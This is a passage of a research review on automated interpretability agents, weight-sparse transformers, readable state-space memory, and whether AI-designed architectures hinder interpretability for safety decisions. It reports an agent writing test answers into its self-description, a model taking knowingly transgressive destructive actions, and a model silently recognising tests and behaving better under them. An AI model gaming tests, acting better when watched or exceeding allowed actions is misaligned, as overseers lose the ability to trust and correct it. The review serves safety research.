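Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on 84 small transformers whose known circuits have 163 parts in total. The agent had to give each part one of five role labels and work out what the whole circuit was for.

| Model running HyVE | Correct labels | Correct account of the task | Code that ran without errors |
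|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 62% |

The labels were fairly easy, since an agent could score 44% by giving every part the most common one. The written descriptions of single parts were harder, and the best model averaged 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents were better at guessing than at testing their guesses. People rated a sample of the experiments and found GPT-5.4's design the soundest, but almost half of its code failed.

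A correct answer also doesn't show that an agent studied the network. On 31 of the circuits, Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general coding agent that used the same Claude model but could choose its own steps. Claude Code identified the task as often as HyVE did, but it changed the network's internal values in only 15 cases. In four cases, it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without ever loading the network.

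HyVE's results on the small circuits did not predict its results on a real language model. On ten parts of an arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B, Claude described eight correctly and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions of the small circuits, got one right and seven wrong. It often described a part as causing the answer just because the answer could be read there with a logit lens.

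*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) tested a similar agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, on six circuits that people had already explained in published papers. The agent ran about 14 experiments on each part of a circuit. Its explanations matched the published ones about as often as those of a simple baseline, in which Claude read a fixed set of results once and ran no experiments.

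Some of that agreement may have come from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the GPT-2 circuit that identifies who receives a gift, it listed the attention heads and their roles without running anything. GPT-5, which judged the answers, also recalled the circuit. An agent studying a new architecture would have no published answer to remember, so these scores may overstate how well it would do.

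### Moving a tool to a new architecture

None of these agents adapted an interpretability tool to a new architecture. HyVE and the agent built by Haklay and colleagues both studied transformers and relied on TransformerLens. Other systems automate more of the usual interpretability work on language models. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), for example, one agent directs others that extract and explain SAE features.

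Parts of the work of adapting tools would suit an AI agent, because it could check its own results. For example, people had to rewrite Mamba-2's layers before they could use attention knockout on them. A rewritten layer has to give the same outputs as the original, so an agent could try many versions and discard any whose outputs differ. This could shorten the delay before a new architecture has usable tools.

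It is harder to check that a tool measures what it is supposed to. For example, matching outputs would not reveal that information still leaks through Mamba's short convolution during knockout. The agents also make basic mistakes on familiar models. Khan and colleagues found that they often misused TransformerLens functions or got array shapes wrong, and an unfamiliar design would give them more chances to make such mistakes.

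### Networks with few connections

Developers could instead build networks that need less explaining. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few other parts (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the share to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models.

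They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they held every other part of the model at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well.

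The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head uses a high average to detect a nested list (a list inside a list). The researchers could predict from the circuit that this method would fail on long nested lists, because the average falls as tokens are added. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one open bracket among 10. The model did fail on such lists, and so did ordinary transformers of similar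 ability.

Gao and colleagues estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser makes the predictions worse. The researchers have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. The three circuits they explained in full took about a day of work each, even though they were chosen because they looked simple.

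Sparse models could still help explain ordinary, dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a learned translation between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second test, on Python's colons, had a weaker effect. Both models were four-layer transformers, and nobody knows whether a sparse transformer could stand in for a network with a different architecture.

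### Explaining one weight at a time

Automated explanation also works better on sparse networks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model explain single weights in MLP layers. They set a weight to zero, collected the text where the network's predictions changed most, and asked the language model to write a short program that identifies where the weight matters. One weight, for example, mattered around words such as "called" and "shouted".

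To test an explanation, they removed the weight everywhere and then put it back only where the program said it mattered. If $E_0$ is the normal error, $E_\varnothing$ the error without the weight and $E_f$ the error after this partial repair, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{E_f - E_0}{E_\varnothing - E_0}.$$

They also restored the weight everywhere except the positions the program identified as important, which should repair almost nothing. Suppose that removing a weight raises the error by 0.010. If restoring it only at the identified positions leaves 0.001 of that increase, and restoring it everywhere else leaves 0.0085, the two repairs recover 90% and 15% of the damage. The explanation passes, because the first figure must be at least 75% and the second at most 25%. A program that applied to more than half of all positions failed automatically.

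In Gao and colleagues' sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights reliably passed on text that the language model had not seen. In a pair of models with the same architecture, 9.6% passed in the sparse one and 1.5% in the dense one. The abstract reports 12–31% for sparse models, which is higher than these strictest results. The explanations describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

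### State-space models with a readable memory

Mamba's state is hard to read because training decides what each number in it means. Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson (2026), in *HiPPO Zoo*, returned to HiPPO, an earlier method in which the numbers have a fixed meaning. It approximates the recent past of a signal $f$ by a sum of standard curves:

$$f(t - \tau) \approx \sum_n s_n(t)\,P_n(\tau).$$

Here $\tau$ is how far back to look, the $P_n$ are known polynomials and the $s_n$ are the numbers in the state. A researcher can therefore plot the history stored in the state by adding up the curves.

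Plain HiPPO can't choose what to remember, so Goffinet and colleagues designed five extensions. Salience HiPPO multiplies the whole update by one learned number, $g(t)$:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = g(t)\,\big(A s + b f(t)\big).$$

When $g(t)$ is near zero, the memory barely changes, so a plot of $g(t)$ shows which inputs the model stores. Associative Memory HiPPO writes values to addresses between 0 and 1 and reads them back. The other three extensions show how past inputs combine, cover many timescales at once, and show how forecast length affects what the model remembers.

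| Model | Copying selected tokens | Recalling paired tokens | Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain HiPPO with an added MLP | 27.7% | 20.4% | 6.80 |
| Salience HiPPO | 100% | 27.1% | 7.52 |
| Associative Memory HiPPO | 65.7% | 100% | 20.41 |
| Mamba | Not reported | Not reported | 5.54 |

Each specialised model was perfect on the task that matched its mechanism and much worse on the other. On real text, both did worse than plain HiPPO with an ordinary MLP, which did much worse than Mamba. Readable memory therefore works well when designers know what the model will need to remember, but they rarely know this for a general language model.

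### What if a search rewarded legibility?

An architecture search could reward designs for being easy to understand as well as for performing well. The language model that judges designs in ASI-ARCH considers complexity, but the system never tests whether anyone can explain the trained network.

In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried such a search on a simpler problem. A coding agent repeatedly rewrote a program that predicts a number from a table of data. Each version received scores for accuracy and legibility. To measure legibility, a second language model read only the program's printed description of itself and answered questions such as what the program would predict for a given input. One of the resulting models, HingeEBM, passed 71% of these tests. TabPFN, a slightly more accurate neural network, passed 17%.

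Singh and colleagues had told the agent not to write test answers into the printed description, but it sometimes did. They noticed because they had kept 157 of the 200 tests hidden, and models with answers written into their descriptions scored much lower on those.

A description can also be easy to read but inaccurate, so a reader who understands it can still be wrong about the model. HingeEBM prints a straight-line equation but predicts with a more precise formula. Suppose a model predicts 0 until $x$ reaches 5 and then adds 2 for every further unit, but is described as $y = x$. The two agree at $x = 0$ and $x = 10$, but at $x = 5$ the description gives 5 and the model gives 0.

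A search for neural architectures could reward small circuits instead of printed descriptions, but it could exploit that score too. It might find a design that has small circuits for the tested tasks and tangled ones for everything else. It might also use a more complicated function inside each neuron, which would reduce the number of connections without simplifying the computation. Hidden tasks would reveal the first problem, but researchers would need to replace them regularly, because a long search can gradually adapt to any test that affects its score. Researchers would have to count the complexity of the neurons as well as the connections to detect the second.

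### Checking explanations without trusting the explainer

If the same kind of AI system designs a network, builds the tools and writes the explanation, it may make the same mistake at every stage. Suppose a designer and a checker each overlook 10% of flaws. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of flaws get past both, but if they overlook the same ones, 10% do.

Using models from different developers helps only partly. Claude and GPT-5 had both memorized the same published circuit, presumably because they were trained on the same papers. The best explainer of a model may also be the model itself, which is the least independent choice. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, cites evidence that models trained to explain their own computations do so better than outside models.

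Researchers can instead use tests whose results don't depend on who wrote the explanation. For example, they can plant a mechanism in a model and check whether the agent finds it. A compiler produced the circuits in HyVE's benchmark by turning short programs into transformers. Further training with interchange interventions then made the weights look more natural while each part kept its role. The compiler only produces transformers, so researchers would need to build an equivalent for a new architecture. The training step might carry over more easily, because it mainly requires activations that researchers can swap.

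Another is to use the explanation to predict what an intervention will do, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did for single weights. Haklay and colleagues apply the idea to groups of attention heads. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. On a scale from −1 to 1, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18 across five tasks, the published human groupings scored 0.02 to 0.21, and the agent's averaged −0.13 to 0.07. The agent's groupings were better than chance but usually worse than people's. This test doesn't need a human answer for comparison, but it checks only which heads belong together, not what they do.

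Researchers can also falsify the evidence to see whether the agent notices. Haklay and colleagues mixed the agent's experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy on the gift-recipient circuit fell sharply once more than 70% of the results were scrambled, so it wasn't relying on memory alone. Below that level its accuracy barely changed, either because it remembered the answer or because it could still find the pattern in the remaining real results.

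A separate AI system can repeat the whole study. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent that reruns the code of interpretability projects and tries to reproduce their results without seeing the report. They tested it on 20 projects by AI agents and 10 by people. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility problem, under a strict standard in which a project failed a check if any of three runs failed it. The agent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers had found, and 51 others. When it could not run code, its agreement with the reviewers dropped from over 80% to about 45%, so an AI reviewer that only reads the report is a poor substitute. The reviewers were three of the paper's authors, and the research agent and the checking agent shared some software. For an AI-designed network, it would be safer to give the replication to a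 model from another developer.

All these tests check the claims in an explanation, but they can miss a mechanism that the explanation leaves out. Even in the sparse model where Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had the most success, 85% of the nonzero weights they sampled had no explanation that reliably passed.

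## Does AI design add to the opacity that trained weights already have?

People designed the sparse transformer whose weights researchers mostly couldn't explain. Having a human designer doesn't make a trained network understandable, so it isn't obvious that researchers lose anything when an AI system designs the architecture instead.

To find out, one has to compare networks of equal capability. A more capable network may be harder to understand whoever designed it, and AI design shouldn't get the blame for that. It also helps to separate an unfamiliar design from an AI author:

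| Equally capable networks | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| A standard transformer and an unusual design by a person | The cost of unfamiliarity |
| An unusual design by a person and the identical code by an AI system | The cost of AI authorship |

In the lower row the code is the same, so training it on the same data from the same random seed would give the same weights, and every probe or patch would give the same result. AI authorship can therefore matter in only two ways. People may know less about why the design is the way it is, and AI systems may produce designs that differ from people's, or many more designs than people do.

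This question is less hypothetical than it was until recently, because AI companies report that their models now do part of their research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision as of August, up from under 1% in February. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company wrote that Claude had produced over 80% of the code it merged in May. OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) to have an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. These are all self-reports, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. AI research also includes much besides architecture, such as preparing data and running evaluations, and none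 of these claims shows that an AI system designed the architecture of a model now in use.

### The case that little is lost

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues against the view that nobody can understand neural networks in any meaningful sense. Potts describes networks as "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves", which should make them easier to study than living things. With AI design, people would no longer design the architecture, but they never designed the weights. An AI-designed network is just as closed, and researchers can still rerun it and overwrite any value inside it.

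Knowing an architecture's intended parts also gives only limited help in understanding the trained network. Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not naturally decompose into their architectural components. Single neurons and heads have mixed roles, and some representations may span several layers. A layer's designer therefore cannot tell from the design where its mechanisms are.

An AI-designed architecture stays readable. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the update rule, parameters and starting values of its AI-discovered design in an appendix, much as a paper about a human design would. Probes, activation patching and sparse autoencoders need only activations, which any such design will have.

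All this is good evidence that most of the opacity comes from training, but there are four arguments that the rest might not be negligible.

### Designers' expectations

People who design a part of an architecture usually have a purpose in mind, and researchers can use that purpose to decide where to look. Attention moves information between positions, so checking which earlier tokens each head reads from was a sensible way to study repeated text. Gu and Dao wanted Mamba to store some tokens and ignore others, so the step size $\Delta_t$ is an obvious quantity to plot. If an AI system found a part by trial and error, researchers might have no known purpose to guide them.

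But human expectations have been an unreliable guide. Shazeer couldn't explain why SwiGLU worked. The word "expert" suggests that each expert in a mixture-of-experts layer has a speciality, but most of the evidence doesn't support this. And Mamba's induction circuit stores its record one token later than a transformer's does, so anyone who expected the two to match would have looked in the wrong place.

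AI systems can also leave fuller records than people usually do. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent logged its reasons and results throughout. In one case it found that a finding from standard networks didn't hold for its unusual one, which an interpretability researcher would want to know. The linear-attention project also keeps its agents' proposals and reviews, though by its own account the agents may make incorrect claims and its safeguards don't guarantee correctness.

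It is harder to tell whether the recorded reason contributed to the design's success. In *Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?*, Sharan, Chirkov and Abbasloo (2026) tested this for AI chips by giving the same agent the same 15 design settings twice, once with their real names and once as anonymous numbers between 0 and 1. With the names, its designs were 12.3% better on average and it needed 70.1% fewer simulations, so it was using knowledge about chips. But when the researchers added a step that criticised each proposal, the agent with anonymous numbers closed most of the gap. An agent can therefore produce a nearly as good design without knowing what any setting means. Chips aren't neural networks, but a good network design would be equally weak evidence that its designer understood it.

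Of the four arguments, this one has the most to do with AI authorship, but the same problem arises when a person finds a design by trial and error and keeps no notes. Researchers could measure how much missing design records matter by planting a mechanism in an AI-designed network and asking two groups to find it, giving the records to only one.

### Selection for performance

A search that rewards only performance does not favor designs that preserve the structure interpretability tools use. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes a prototype by Andrej Karpathy in which an AI agent edits a training program, runs it for five minutes, measures how well the model predicts held-out text, and keeps or undoes the edit based on that result. The loop does not check whether the model still has an additive residual stream.

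Such a loop can also discard structure by accident. Suppose an agent proposes ten edits, each of which removes something researchers rely on but makes no real difference to performance. The measured scores still vary by chance, and the loop keeps the original only if it scores best of the 11 versions. The chance that it accepts at least one edit is therefore 10/11, or about 91%.

Where readable structure lowers performance, the search will select against it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, notes that models designed to be interpretable typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks.

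Human designers also select for performance. Developers adopted mixture-of-experts layers and Muon because they save computing power. They keep the residual stream because deep networks train better with it, and the same advantage would favor keeping it in an automated search. Understanding how models work sometimes helps people build better ones, too. Potts credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state-space models, such as H3 and BASED.

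Quintin Pope was more optimistic in the comments on *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor*, a 2021 forum post about networks that redesign themselves. He argued that training should push a network's parts towards consistent internal representations, because they have to exchange results. The network also has to turn those representations into text that people can read, so researchers should be able to apply the same translation to its intermediate values. The logit lens works on many transformers for roughly this reason. But it fails on Huginn's R4 block, which shows that parts of a network can share a format that the usual translation doesn't fit.

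AI authorship matters here mainly because an agent can run so many trials. It could run a five-minute experiment up to 288 times a day, and each run is another chance to lose a property that nobody measures. Developers can prevent much of this loss by specifying the interface in advance, as Liu and colleagues did in ASI-ARCH.

### Designs that change faster than tools

The 2021 post predicts that interpretability will fail. When Pope objected, its author replied that the difficulty is more in keeping up with a rapidly changing architecture than in decoding a fixed one. The author thought the outcome would depend on how complex the systems become, how fast the cost of interpreting them grows, and how much people are willing to spend. The covered-share formula supports this view.

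Pope expected much less change. He pointed out that a specialist in human brains can easily adapt to squirrel brains, and he predicted that architecture searches would stay close to a handful of designs that work well.

The evidence so far mostly supports his view. ASI-ARCH repeatedly used gates and convolutions. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), a test of AI agents on computer hardware design, found that the agents mostly combined existing human ideas and adjusted the settings. The AI judge flagged one design as novel, GPT-5.5's rule for choosing what to remove from a processor's cache. The rule ignored how recently the processor had used each item, and its score was only 0.91 times that of the standard rule. More capable systems may depart further from familiar designs, but these results can't show how far.

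An automated search also changes designs much faster than a company does. But researchers need tools only for an architecture that someone trains at full size and uses, not for all 1,773 of ASI-ARCH's experiments. AI agents might also help build those tools faster.

Frequent changes of architecture make interpretability harder, whether people or AI systems design them. A large human team that replaced its architecture every six months would cause the same problem, but AI systems could make that pace practical.

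### Many designs at once

Nearly all of the field's effort goes into transformers, so one team's methods and findings help the others. Suppose 100 researchers divide their time equally among $n$ architectures, and a share $s$ of their work applies to all of them. Each architecture then gets the benefit of

$$100\left(s + \frac{1-s}{n}\right)$$

researchers. With ten architectures, that comes to 10 researchers if nothing carries over and 64 if 60% does. How much diversity matters therefore depends heavily on $s$, which nobody has measured.

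Even small architectural changes made by humans may keep interpretability findings from carrying over. In grouped-query attention, which many developers now use, several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) tested how often a single head could flip a model's answer. The most influential heads did so in 43–63% of cases in models with standard attention, but in only 20% in models with grouped-query attention. The paper warns that findings about standard attention may not hold for grouped-query attention. It also found that different models' activations were similar before the layers where the models settle on an answer (0.875 on a scale from 0 to 1) but not after them (0.274). It concludes that findings about how models process their input should carry over better than findings about how they reason. This prediction is based on the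 similarity of activations, which has been a poor guide to mechanisms elsewhere.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two networks share an explanation before anyone has written that explanation down. They treat two explanations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent, and estimate this from the models' internal representations. If a new architecture matched an older one on some task, researchers could save time by starting from what they already know about the older one. Sun and Toneva tried the method only on transformers.

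Ten companies that each kept a human-designed architecture secret would divide researchers' efforts just as badly, so this argument doesn't depend on AI authorship. AI systems could make it easy to design a separate architecture for every product, but a company that did so would give up shared software and chips tuned to a common design.

### When would the loss matter for safety?

A less readable architecture affects safety only if developers rely on interpretability for a decision that other evidence can't support. If behavioural tests and a model's written reasoning are enough to decide whether to release it, developers lose little when sparse autoencoders don't work on its architecture.

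*Pando* (2026) helps to show when evidence from outside a model isn't enough to predict its behavior. An AI agent saw a model's answers to ten questions and had to predict the model's decisions on new ones. Sometimes the agent also got the output of an interpretability tool. The model's own explanations could be faithful, missing or misleading. When they were faithful, questioning the model worked at least as well as any tool that analyzed its internals. Gradient-based attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input affected the output, became useful when the explanations were missing or misleading, but most of the other tools still failed.

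This is fairly good news for new architectures, because gradient-based attribution works on any network trained with gradients. But if a design reasoned without writing down its steps, developers would lose one of the explanations that make interpretability tools less necessary. If the design were also unfamiliar, they would need those tools more, but the tools would be less ready for it.

People disagree about how long this need will last. Barez and colleagues suggest that better training might eventually prevent many of the failures that now require looking inside a model. They expect interpretability to remain indispensable in the near future for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss. They also warn that capable models might learn to hide information from published tools, which could happen in an ordinary transformer too.

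### How far developers rely on it in 2026

In its safety documents, Anthropic treats interpretability as one source of evidence among many. Its February 2026 risk report contains Anthropic's argument that its model could not have undermined the company's alignment assessment, which tests for unwanted goals and behaviour. The supporting evidence is grouped under seven headings, including "Exploratory interpretability investigations" and one on the model's limited reliability on complex tasks.

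Interpretability played a larger part in the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in April. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary, Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer about two thirds of the way through the model and found features for concepts such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* explains that researchers also used activations to detect when the model recognised a test without saying so, then suppressed those representations to see whether its behaviour changed. Interpretability comes close here to providing evidence that no other method can, because a model that silently recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

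Before Anthropic's staff could use the model in tools that let it act on its own, a team that included interpretability researchers had 24 hours to run about a dozen kinds of check. These checks didn't give enough warning. *Section 4a*, another summary of the same system card, notes that they missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only later, when staff used the model under monitoring.

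In June, Anthropic used interpretability to help explain behaviour it had already seen in Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic wrote that its analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". This affects how worrying the behaviour is, because knowingly breaking a rule needs a different remedy from misunderstanding it.

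The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August. In its September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes its increased uncertainty about its models to recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

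These documents come from one developer that does a lot of interpretability research, so they don't show how much other developers rely on it. Potts described a similar balance in 2025. He noted that, as far as the public knew, OpenAI had found and fixed GPT-4o's extreme sycophancy without help from analysis of its circuits or activations. He said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

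A new architecture might do more immediate harm to another kind of evidence, comparison with previously assessed models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 supports its risk assessment partly by comparing the model with Fable 5, a more capable model that the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview also lists experience with earlier models as evidence. Such comparisons are most convincing when the models are built alike. If an AI system had redesigned the network between the two models, Anthropic would have to show that its experience with the old model still applied, even if it had never used interpretability to assess either one.
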